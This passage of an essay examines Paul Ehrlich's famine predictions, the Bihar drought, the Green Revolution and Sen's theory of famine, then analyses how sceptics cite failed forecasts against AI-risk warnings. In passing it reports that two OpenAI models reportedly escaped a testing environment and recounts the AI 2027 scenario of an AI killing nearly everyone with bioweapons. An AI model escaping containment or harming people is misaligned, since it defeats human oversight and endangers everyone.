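The drought was worst in Bihar, a poor northern state of more than 50 million people. Its grain harvest in 1966–67 was about half the normal size, and in the districts of Patna and Gaya only about a fifth. The government more than doubled the grain it distributed there, to about two million tons in 1967, but the food available per person still fell by roughly 30%. The central government had made the shortage worse by banning private traders from moving grain between states. The ban was meant to help the government buy grain in states with a surplus, but it also kept out merchants who would have brought food to Bihar.

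In *The Political Uses of Crisis* (1986), the political scientist Paul Brass describes the crisis as one of the region's worst droughts and crop failures of the twentieth century. He found that the governments and agencies that eventually sent relief accepted its seriousness only "gradually and reluctantly". This complicates Pielke's account, in which officials mostly exaggerated. Politicians had reasons to overstate the danger in Washington and understate it in India, where it reflected on their own record.

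Officials reported no deaths from starvation. Critics disputed this at the time, and the authorities had a motive to keep the number at zero, since they would have been blamed for any deaths. Families lost livestock and sold what they owned. Deaths from disease may have risen substantially, but nobody has a reliable total. India's death rate was then around 20 per thousand, so if the rate in Bihar had doubled for a whole year, about a million more people would have died. That would have been a major famine, but the death toll would still have been only about one two-hundredth of the smallest number that fits Ehrlich's forecast.

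The relief effort probably prevented many deaths. It supplied imported grain, paid hungry people to work on public projects, and gave free meals to those who could not work. If India averted a famine in the 1960s, this is the most likely case, and high-yield varieties had almost no part in preventing it.

### Did Indian harvests grow any faster?

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone raised a more basic objection to the standard story in a 2019 review of recent histories of the Green Revolution. He argued that India's total food output grew no faster after dwarf wheat arrived than before. Official figures for grain and pulses per person support this claim for the first decade.

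| India, grain and pulses per person (1961 = 100) | 1961–65 | 1966 | 1967 | 1971–75 | 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 97 | 79 | 80 | 97 | 104 |
| Available after trade and changes in government stocks | 98 | 87 | 86 | 94 | 98 |

Indians produced no more food per person in the early 1970s than in the early 1960s, and had slightly less to eat. In the drought years, production per person fell by about a fifth, but imports kept supplies from falling nearly as much. In 1975 the index of available food was 87, as low as in 1966, but India had no famine.

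Keeping up with population was still an achievement. Farmers had earlier raised output partly by ploughing new land, but by the mid-1960s little good land was left. Without higher yields, production per person would probably have started to fall. India also used the extra grain to replace imports and build up a reserve, so the increase hardly appears in the second row of the table. When drought struck again in 1979–80, the harvest in northern India fell about 30% below its recent average. The government paid people in grain from its own stores to work on public projects, without having to wait for an American president to release each shipment.

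The historian Kapil Subramanian questions how much of the growth in yields came from the new seed. According to SciTechDaily's summary, his 2015 study shows that India also relied on large investments in rural electricity, which powered irrigation pumps, and on government management of the markets for farm supplies, credit and grain. This fits the spread of tube-wells in Punjab and elsewhere. The study corrects accounts that credit the growth in yields to Borlaug's wheat alone.

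The seed could still have mattered a great deal. Suppose that a new variety alone adds half a ton per hectare, a well alone adds half a ton, and the two together add two tons. Removing either one would lose a ton and a half, or three quarters of the gain. Estimates of what would have happened without the new varieties include this joint effect, because farmers bought much of the extra water and fertiliser to use with the new seed. Adding these estimates to similar ones for irrigation would therefore count the joint effect twice.

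### Why people starve

Amartya Sen's work on the Bengal famine of 1943 shows why food per person is a poor guide to famine. Sen calculated that Bengal's rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Historians still argue about the size of the shortage, but few think it was large enough to explain the deaths by itself.

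Sen explained the famine in terms of entitlements. A person's entitlement is all the food they can legally obtain by growing it, earning it, trading for it or receiving it as aid. A labourer's entitlement depends on finding work, on the wage and on the price of rice. If a day's wage buys three kilograms of rice and the price triples while the wage stays the same, it buys only one, and a poor family can starve even though local shops have rice. In Calcutta the price of rice rose more than two and a half times between December 1942 and August 1943. Wartime spending gave soldiers, factory workers and civil servants more money to spend on rice, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Fishermen, barbers and others who sold goods or services to villagers lost customers.

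Sen put the death toll at about three million. The demographer Tim Dyson argues in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia* that Sen relied on poor data for West Bengal, which was only part of the province. Using records for the whole of Bengal, Dyson estimates about 2.1 million deaths. He also finds that the death rate was nearly normal again by 1945, whereas Sen believed it had stayed high for years. These corrections do not change Sen's explanation of what caused the famine.

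India's longer history supports Sen. According to official figures, which may exaggerate the decline, food production per person fell by about a third between the 1890s and the early 1940s. Yet large famines became rare between 1900 and 1943. From the 1880s the colonial government wrote famine codes instructing local officials how to recognise a crisis and to offer hard manual work, at a wage just high enough to live on, to anyone who wanted it. The low wage kept out people who did not need help, so officials did not have to judge millions of cases. People who could not work received grain or money. The codes failed when officials paid too little or refused to apply them, as in Bengal in 1943, but independent India kept the method and made it more generous.

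The number of people who die after a failed harvest also depends on disease. Dyson found that in the great Indian famines of the late nineteenth century, death rates stayed low for months after the crops failed. They peaked about a year later, when the rains returned and malaria spread among weakened people. Some crop failures led to no such peak. In 1905–06 farm output in parts of the Bombay region fell to about a quarter of normal, but the death rate also fell, from over 40 per thousand to between 32 and 35. Early and fairly generous relief helped, and the dry weather may have suppressed plague. Indian experience since the 1880s therefore already gave strong reason to doubt forecasts that inferred deaths from the food supply alone.

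The new crops still matter under Sen's theory, because the size of the harvest affects the price of food. Evenson and Gollin estimate that without them, food would have cost a third to two thirds more in 2000. A landless family that spent most of its income on grain would then have been much closer to starvation whenever work ran short. Evenson and Gollin also found that farmers gained only where the new varieties cut their costs by more than prices fell. That excluded many farmers in sub-Saharan Africa, who did particularly badly, according to Mantell (2003). A family that sold millet in a dry region, for example, could have lost income because wheat grown elsewhere had become cheaper.

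### How large a famine could the new crops have prevented?

There is strong evidence that the new crops improved nutrition and infant survival, and fairly good evidence that they raised incomes. It is much harder to show that they prevented a famine. If they did, the most plausible time was during the world grain shortage of 1972 to 1974. If Asian farmers had also produced a tenth less grain, their governments would have had to try to import the difference when grain was already scarce. This could plausibly have led to several more famines on the scale of the one in Bangladesh, which killed as many as 1.5 million people.

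It would take more than 130 such famines to kill 200 million people, the minimum implied by Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions". Imports and relief would have had to fail almost everywhere at once, for years. The United States was still paying farmers to leave land idle in the early 1970s, so it could have grown more grain within a season or two, though perhaps too late to save some people. India had shown in Bihar and Maharashtra that even a poor government could keep most people alive through a terrible harvest. Given these facts, I think an averted famine would plausibly have killed millions, possibly tens of millions if several large governments had behaved badly.

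Better evidence could change this estimate. India's National Sample Survey recorded what households at different income levels ate. Researchers could use those records to estimate how many families could no longer have bought enough food to survive at the higher prices of a 1973 without the new varieties. If the number came to hundreds of millions, and shipping and stock records showed that exporters could not have supplied them, the case that the new varieties averted a catastrophe would be far stronger. Death registers from the droughts of 1972–73 and 1979–80 could test this more directly. If deaths rose much more in districts without the new varieties than in equally dry districts that had them and received similar relief, the seed itself was preventing famine deaths.

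The case would be weaker if old field trials showed that tall wheat, with a reliable well and a moderate amount of fertiliser, yielded nearly as much as dwarf wheat on ordinary farms. India could then have managed without Borlaug's seed for longer than most accounts assume.

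## How do people arguing about AI use this history?

Writers who cite Ehrlich in the AI debate mostly use a short version of the story, in which he predicted mass starvation and it never came. They tend to leave out the drought, the grain shipments and the dispute over what dwarf wheat achieved. Two of the clearest examples date from 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Two articles from 2023

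In March of that year Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter in which they asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too little. He wrote in Time that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a ban.

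In the same week, Archie McKenzie compared Yudkowsky with Ehrlich in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). McKenzie opened with "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and said a reader could take the sentence for Yudkowsky's, although Ehrlich had said it in 1970. He also paired Ehrlich's claim that most victims of the greatest cataclysm in history were already alive with Yudkowsky's claim that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". McKenzie called both men fatalists who think people can do nothing but wait for death.

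That description fits the first page of *The Population Bomb* better than it fits Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Ehrlich wrote that "any crash programs" would not prevent the famines, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast applied only if somebody built the AI, and he wanted governments to prevent that. McKenzie quotes his demand that they track every sale of the chips used to train AI, which would be pointless if nothing could help. But Yudkowsky had also written that he saw no hopeful outcomes on his own model of the problem, so McKenzie had some grounds for the description.

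In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023), the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, listed Ehrlich among four failed prophets. Of the other three, the philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that three quarters of animal species would be extinct by 2000. The geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022, and that the consequences might even include human extinction. Bailey concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt".

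Of the four, only Ehrlich flatly predicted mass human death by a fixed date. Russell gave survival a one-in-four chance, so our survival is evidence against his forecast but doesn't refute it. Ripley's forecast was about other species, and Campbell mentioned extinction only as a possibility.

### The editorial against Jacob Coxon

People made the comparison again in September 2026. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A very similar post by OpenAI's Jan Leike,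 who resigned in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

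The American opinion site Issues & Insights replied on 11 September with *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). The editorial opens with three quotations, from Coxon, Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, and later quotes President Jimmy Carter. The editorial board wrote that it would worry about Coxon's warning if it had not already heard "countless predictions" of the same kind.

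The four statements are less alike than they appear. For Ehrlich, the board chose his worst forecast, the one in *Mademoiselle*, and they are right that nothing like it happened. Thunberg's sentence is conditional, and its five years are a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction. Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil by the end of the 1980s, but his speech made this conditional on demand growing by 5% a year. The heading quotes Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", but his post, which the editorial quotes further down, says that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by then, which is a claim about what insiders think. Hubinger's statement partly supports that claim, although his figure covers ten years rather than the four left in this decade.

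### Pinker's case

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against doomsday forecasts in general since at least 2018. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he puts "civilization-ending overpopulation" first among the fears of recent decades, though he does not mention Ehrlich. He notes that the world has increasingly fed itself, "contrary to Malthusian predictions", and credits farm science, democratic government and above all the fall in births that follows when countries escape poverty and illiteracy. Falling births are a better explanation for the long run than for the 1970s.

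Pinker compares the fear of AI to the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, and in the 1990s experts warned that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs, almost nothing went wrong, and the repairers took the credit. Pinker objects that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either. They serve as a comparison group that went without the remedy, which the argument over the Green Revolution mostly lacks. The group is imperfect, because an unprepared business could have been running software that its maker had already repaired.

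Besides the historical argument, Pinker makes two others against AI catastrophe. He argues that people who expect an AI to seize power confuse intelligence with the will to dominate, two traits that evolution happened to combine in humans. He responds to the fear that an AI would destroy us while pursuing a goal we had given it by arguing that this would require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine to be so foolish that they didn't test it.

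In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published by the online magazine Quillette, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous". Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Much of their disagreement is about the nature of intelligence. Pinker denies that it is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing until a machine knows everything.

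Pinker's second Quillette essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on 23 November. It opens with the *AI 2027* scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

### Ehrlich as one of a series

The fullest recent argument from the pattern of past warnings is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, a few weeks after Ehrlich's death. His list of warnings begins after the First World War, when politicians and writers expected new weapons to end civilisation. Later entries include radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

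He thinks these fears follow a pattern. Specialists describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then publish a vivid scenario set within a decade or two, with careful caveats that activists, journalists and film-makers drop. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, and nobody announces that the danger has passed. His main complaint about the AI version is that its proponents jump from showing that a catastrophe is possible to believing that it will happen soon.

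Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs its own assessment. The contents of a list like his also depend heavily on who writes it. He counts global warming among the apocalypses that people got tired of waiting for, while Pinker, who dislikes talk of doom just as much, calls climate change and nuclear war real threats that nobody is close to solving.

### Using the history the other way

Other writers draw more hopeful lessons from the history of food. In *The Wizard and the Prophet* (2018), the journalist Charles Mann contrasts the "wizard" Norman Borlaug, who met scarcity with invention, and the "prophet" William Vogt, who wanted people to live within limits. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, borrowed Mann's labels for a 2023 draft called "Wizards and prophets of AI". He had earlier defended what he calls solutionism, the view that people should take a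 danger seriously and expect to solve it by hard work. One of his examples is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that wheat would run short as natural fertiliser ran out, and urged chemists to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. German chemists did so within fifteen years.

The sceptics' own accounts contain similar cases. Landau-Taylor writes that the normal operation of industry solved the problem of pollution, but he adds that this took research into scrubbers and landfills, and that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Pollution was therefore a real danger that people had to recognise and pay to reduce.

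### Five arguments in one

The sceptical texts combine at least five arguments that have different premises and conclusions. McKenzie uses all of them in about a thousand words.

| Argument | Pessimists Archive | Bailey | Pinker, 2018 | Palladium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such predictions usually fail | Ehrlich | Russell, Ehrlich, Ripley, Campbell | Overpopulation, resource depletion, Y2K | Every entry since 1918 |
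| People are drawn to gloom | Evolution made us see doom | – | Mental biases, and respect for those who sound grave | Public demand for apocalypse stories |
| Ingenuity solves such problems | Farming became more efficient | Developers learn by trial and error | Farm science, markets, substitutes | Cleaner industry, cheaper materials |
| Prophets avoid dates and never admit error | Yudkowsky will never concede | – | Odds only measure the forecaster's confidence | Careful authors speak only of possibilities |
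| Acting on the warnings does harm | Forced sterilisation, delayed medicines | – | The missile gap, the Iraq war | Frightened people forgo children or savings |

A reader can accept one of these and reject the rest. The fifth, for example, could be correct even if the danger from AI is real.

### The record of past predictions

The argument from the record is that people without expertise in AI should start with a low probability of AI catastrophe and raise it only for strong evidence about AI in particular. Its first premise is that educated people have often predicted, over the past century, that technology or population growth would soon destroy civilisation or kill a large part of humanity, and that none of those predictions came true. Its second premise is that non-experts cannot point to any reliable difference between the old warnings and the new one.

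Stated this way, the argument does not claim that AI is safe, and Pinker says that Y2K does not mean every warning is a false alarm. Critics can attack the second premise or the third. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Landau-Taylor counts this forecast as a failure because civilisation survived, though by his figures the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, and up to 40% in the worst-hit regions. Anyone who asked only whether the politicians of 1932 were right to fear mass death would have to count the forecast as a success.

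The entries on such lists are also not all independent. Landau-Taylor notes that Ehrlich was later a chief organiser of the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, so two of the listed fears had the same leading advocate.

### The appetite for gloom

The second argument is that the number and popularity of alarming predictions are poor evidence of danger. People overestimate dangers they can easily picture. Audiences and editors reward people who give warnings, and tend to see calmer people as complacent. Alarming predictions would therefore be common whether or not the dangers were real.

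The audience figures for Coxon's resignation support this fairly well. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post reached roughly a million people, about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had improved in seven months. He points instead to growing anger about data centres, and to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence against Coxon either.

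Some sceptics go further and question the motives of people who warn about AI. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* calls alarm about AI an "elite boondoggle" through which company founders, academics and failed politicians reinvent themselves as public intellectuals. On the left, the technology critic Paris Marx has described talk of apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Neither account easily explains Coxon, who gained a very large audience but gave up a job at one of the leading AI companies to get it.

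The sceptics also disagree about where the appetite for predictions of doom comes from. McKenzie attributes it to millions of years of evolution, and Pinker traces it back at least to the Hebrew prophets. Landau-Taylor finds almost no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before 1918. If he is right, the fear appeared just after people had seen industrial weapons kill on a new scale, and some of it may have been a reasonable response to what they saw. He concedes this when he agrees that technology's power to destroy grows over time.

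### Ingenuity

The optimists' argument is close to Julian Simon's theory of resources. When people notice a danger, they look for ways to reduce it, and they have often found better ways than those who warned of it thought possible. A forecaster who assumes people will keep using today's methods will therefore exaggerate the danger. On this view, if problems with AI also appear gradually, in systems too weak to do great damage, engineers should solve most of them in time, even if nobody can yet say how.

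Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, a 2026 essay on Ehrlich's death that does not discuss AI, concedes that nobody can rely on human innovation but argues that such a persistent pattern belongs in any forecast. Bailey applies this idea to AI by pointing to trial and error. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted to release weaker systems first so that developers would never face a "one shot to get it right" situation. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone should design controls before knowing how the systems will fail.

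The main disagreement is over whether people would still be in control after the first serious failure. In Landau-Taylor's summary, Yudkowsky argues that the method for giving a superhuman AI the right goals must work on the first attempt. If so, experience with weaker systems might not be enough. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Optimists can cite this as a case of people noticing a small failure and reacting, while pessimists can reply that the developers failed to contain systems much weaker than the ones they plan to build.

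This argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from the record, because if ingenuity prevented the famine, the warning was not a false alarm. McKenzie uses Ehrlich for both arguments. He calls the famines "illusory" but also writes that we can innovate our way out of scarcity.

### Dates and admissions

Forecasters who want others to trust a prediction should say what would show it to be wrong, and by when. According to the fourth argument, those who warn about AI either give no such test or move the date when it arrives, without becoming any less confident. If so, the lack of a refutation doesn't support their predictions, and other people can learn little from their confidence. McKenzie asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and answers that there will never be one. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky deliberately avoids specific dates. He also cites *AI 2027*, which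 added a note explaining that 2027 was only its most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

Ehrlich illustrates only half of this argument, because he did name a decade. Several people who warn about AI now give dates or odds too. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects an AI that can match an AI company's researchers to arrive during 2027. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI will have killed or enslaved people, or otherwise ended normal life.

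It is hard to check a probability like this one. If the year passes without the disaster, someone who gave it no chance will have forecast only slightly better than Shlegeris, since he thought that outcome 80% likely. Pinker makes a more basic objection in the essay from *Enlightenment Now*. He argues that such a figure only expresses the forecaster's "subjective confidence", because nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) credits him with a shorter version, "moods with decimal points". The objection applies equally to anyone who says the risk is tiny.

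A bet like Simon's would force both sides to commit themselves, but nobody can collect after an extinction. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky thus accepted a specific date, which McKenzie thought he would never do. But the terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone with no fear of AI might also take, so the bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes.

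### The harm of acting

The last argument would still matter if all the others failed. People who believe that a catastrophe is coming will support measures they would normally reject, and money and attention spent on one danger are not available for others. If the danger is unreal, the harm and waste can be enormous, with no benefit. High stakes alone therefore cannot justify drastic action, and the more harm a remedy could do, the better the evidence its supporters need.

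Pinker's examples come from war. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. He adds that despair can discourage people from acting. In a 2013 survey of four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

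McKenzie blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. He also argues that a pause in AI research would kill people by delaying medicines that AI could help to discover. Yudkowsky could accept that a pause would cause those deaths and still want one, if he thinks everyone will die otherwise. How much harm is acceptable in a precaution therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which this argument cannot establish.

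## Do past failed predictions make a new warning less likely to be true?

In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote an essay about people who kept telling him that because some past worry came to nothing, the worry about AI would too. Most of them cited overpopulation or global cooling. A long social-media thread about coffee prompted the essay. It recalled that kings and queens once feared coffee houses would foster revolution. Alexander called this kind of argument the "coffeepocalypse".

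Alexander objected that one failed alarm, such as the one over coffee, proves nothing. People sometimes worry needlessly and sometimes with good reason, and a single example cannot show which kind of worry AI is. He compared the argument to hearing that someone wrongly denied that halibut are fish, and concluding that AI must be a fish too. The alarm over coffee was also not clearly false, since Alexander noted that people organising in coffee houses contributed to the French Revolution and to the English one of 1688.

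He then looked for a better argument these people might have in mind. They might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but overpopulation isn't a technology. Or they might mean that the world has never ended, but Ehrlich predicted mass deaths, which do happen, rather than the death of everyone. Alexander gave the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples of prophecies that came true. Only the war is a good example, because hardly anyone forecast the other two before people began dying of them.

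If the story about coffee is meant as a lesson in humility, it refutes only people who are certain of a catastrophe, and few are. It may instead be meant to remind listeners of other false alarms. Alexander replied with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and al-Qaeda. He thought that anyone who judges a new warning by past false alarms should first show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, which almost nobody has tried to do.

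He also considered whether each example might be a small piece of evidence. Learning that Russia has good tanks doesn't prove that Russia will win a war, but it might raise a listener's estimate a little. However, someone looking for Russian strengths would find a few whichever side was winning, so their example should hardly change the estimate. Similarly, someone looking for a failed prediction will always find Ehrlich's, whether or not the new warning is true.

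Alexander admitted that his own side argues like this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. This argument has the same form as the story about coffee, because it shows only that one expert was once wrong. Yet Alexander had thought it a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. At the end of the essay, he was still unsure why such arguments persuade people.

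### How much a warning should change anyone's mind

Alexander is right about single examples, but sceptics don't need to prove, as he asked, that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers. They only need to show that people sound alarms about as readily when nothing is wrong as when something is. If that is true, an alarm gives no reason to think danger more likely, however sincere the people raising it are. A long list of failed predictions is at least relevant to this claim about base rates.

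Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far the argument goes. Let p be the chance that a danger is real before anyone warns of it, h the share of real dangers that prompt a warning, and f the share of harmless things that prompt one. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real becomes

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that ten of 1,000 possible dangers are real and that people warn of nine of them. The table shows how likely a warning is to be true, depending on how often people also warn of the 990 harmless ones.

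| Share of harmless things that prompt a warning | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 9 | 495 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 891 | 1.0% |

If people warn of 90% of harmless things and 90% of real dangers, a warning is no evidence either way, and the chance of danger stays at 1%. Sceptics can normally use a poor record to discount a warning, but not to argue that the danger is less likely than it seemed before the warning. A warning would lower the chance of danger only if people warned of real dangers less often than of harmless things. If they warned of 45% of real dangers and 90% of harmless things, a warning would halve the chance to about 0.5%. That could happen where real dangers are dull or secret and imaginary ones make good stories, but nobody has shown that it is true of warnings in general.

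The 10% row is a problem for anyone who argues from a list of failures. In that row, danger is eight times as likely after a warning as before it, so people would be foolish to ignore the warning. Yet there are eleven false alarms for every correct warning. A historian who listed all the false alarms could give readers the impression that warnings are worthless.

A few days after Ehrlich's death, a columnist in The Washington Times (2026) compared him with meteorologists whose storm warnings had just closed schools and offices, though only ordinary rain arrived. About seven in ten American tornado warnings are false alarms. But a tornado is very unlikely in any one place on any one afternoon, so a warning that raises the chance to three in ten is a very good reason to take shelter.

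To know whether the 10% row or the 90% row applies, a sceptic would need to know how many harmless things nobody warned about. No one has counted them, but there must be a great many. Refrigerators, ballpoint pens and contact lenses came into use without any well-known forecast of mass death. If they belong in the count, people make such forecasts about only a tiny share of harmless inventions, so a forecast is informative when it does come. A sceptic could reasonably reply that the count should cover only things powerful enough to look like a threat to civilisation, which would exclude ballpoint pens. People have probably raised false alarms about a much larger share of those powerful things.

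The example also assumes that all warnings are alike and that a listener hears only one. A second, independent warning would raise the chance in the 50% row from 1.8% to about 3.2%. But people who warn about AI read one another's work, so their warnings are far from independent and this calculation doesn't apply to them. Warnings also usually come with reasons, and someone who can check those reasons has less need to know how often other people's warnings have failed.

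### Twenty false alarms in a row

The table needs a starting probability, and for a new danger there may be no agreed figure. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a record of successes and failures alone. If s of n past cases turned out a certain way, the chance that the next one will is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next warning is true at 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, after 20 false warnings of catastrophe. After 100 false warnings, the estimate is 1 in 102. It would take 998 in a row to bring it down to 1 in 1,000.

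Laplace's rule first treats every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each false alarm then makes the high rates less plausible. If half of all warnings were correct, a run of 20 failures would happen about one time in a million, whereas if 5% were correct, it would happen about 36% of the time. After 20 failures, the average of the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each remains, is 1 in 22.

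The rule starts by treating every possible rate of correct warnings as equally likely, so it gives the first warning a one-in-two chance of being right. That is absurdly high for a forecast of the end of civilisation. Someone who began as if they had already seen 99 false alarms and one correct warning would start at 1 in 100 and reach 1 in 120 after 20 more failures. A sceptic can therefore justify a very low probability, but mostly through the starting assumption rather than the record of failed predictions.

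Laplace's rule also assumes that all the warnings have the same unknown chance of being right, and that one failure does not make another more likely. Ehrlich's warnings about food, metals and economic collapse violate the second assumption, because they all rested on the same theory and failed together. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) says he "seemingly never encountered a prediction of doom that he failed to embrace", and cites his support for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that predicted economic collapse as resources ran out. If 20 entries on a list amount to only ten separate tests, the estimated chance that the next warning is right rises to 1 in 12.

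These shared failures are good evidence against the theory behind them. In 2018 Ehrlich said that the collapse of civilisation within decades was a "near certainty". *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a blog post written in response, argues that his earlier mistake was a reason for scepticism, because he might still be relying on the same false premises, but did not prove him wrong this time. Other people's warnings can sensibly be tested in the same way, by checking whether they share those premises. Ehrlich's failure is strong evidence against a forecast that compares population with farmland, but much weaker evidence against a forecast about software whose makers cannot control it, which shares almost none of his premises.

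The past could lower the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe in one way. Since 1968 the world's population has more than doubled, and civilisation has coped. People who think modern societies adapt well to large shocks can fairly cite this as evidence. But the evidence is the absence of a disaster, so it would be just as strong if Ehrlich had never predicted one.

### Choosing the comparison

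All these calculations depend on which earlier warnings count as comparable. Warnings about AI belong to several reference classes, and Ehrlich's forecast belongs to only one of the classes below.

| Reference class | A warning that failed | A warning that came true | Does Ehrlich belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of human extinction | All so far | None | No |
| Forecasts of mass death | Ehrlich on famine | C. P. Snow on famine | Yes |
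| Fears of a new technology | Escaped genetically engineered microbes, 1970s | Leaded petrol, 1920s | No |
| Warnings by specialists in the subject | Swine flu, 1976 | New Orleans floods, before 2005 | No |

The record of past predictions depends on which ones are counted. Past forecasts of extinction have all failed, but many warnings by specialists were right. Even the famine forecasts made in 1968 have a mixed record, because Snow expected millions of deaths and Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions. Forecasts of mass death seem to fail more often the more deaths they predict, which favours the sceptics, since warnings of AI catastrophe predict the largest number possible.

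There is no rule for choosing the correct reference class. A narrow one may contain only two or three cases, while a broad one includes cases that have little to do with AI. The choice should depend on why warnings turn out right or wrong. If they fail mainly because people enjoy gloom, all frightening forecasts belong in the same class. If they fail because forecasters misunderstand how the harm would come about, a warning about AI should be compared with warnings from people who understood their own subject about as well.

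The choice can affect an estimate more than anything known about AI itself. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe ("P(doom)" in slang) at 42% based only on the arguments about AI, then lowers it to 17% after taking everything else into account. An earlier version used a discount that cut the risk more than tenfold, a method the post now calls "completely wrong". Both final numbers depend mainly on a judgment about how large the discount should be, even though they look precise.

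Lists of failed predictions usually mix different kinds of predictions. The British science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks people are addicted to frightening predictions, lists about fifteen from the past half century, including population explosions, global famines, killer bees, falling sperm counts, acid rain, the thinning ozone layer and the Y2K bug. He concedes that there have been real emergencies and even mass tragedies, but says all these fears were exaggerated. An exaggerated danger can still be real, though, and governments removed much of the danger to the ozone layer by banning the chemicals that damaged it.

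### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2013 the European Environment Agency published the most systematic attempt to check lists of supposed false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, many of them from a few books by well-known sceptics. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later research had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

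| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
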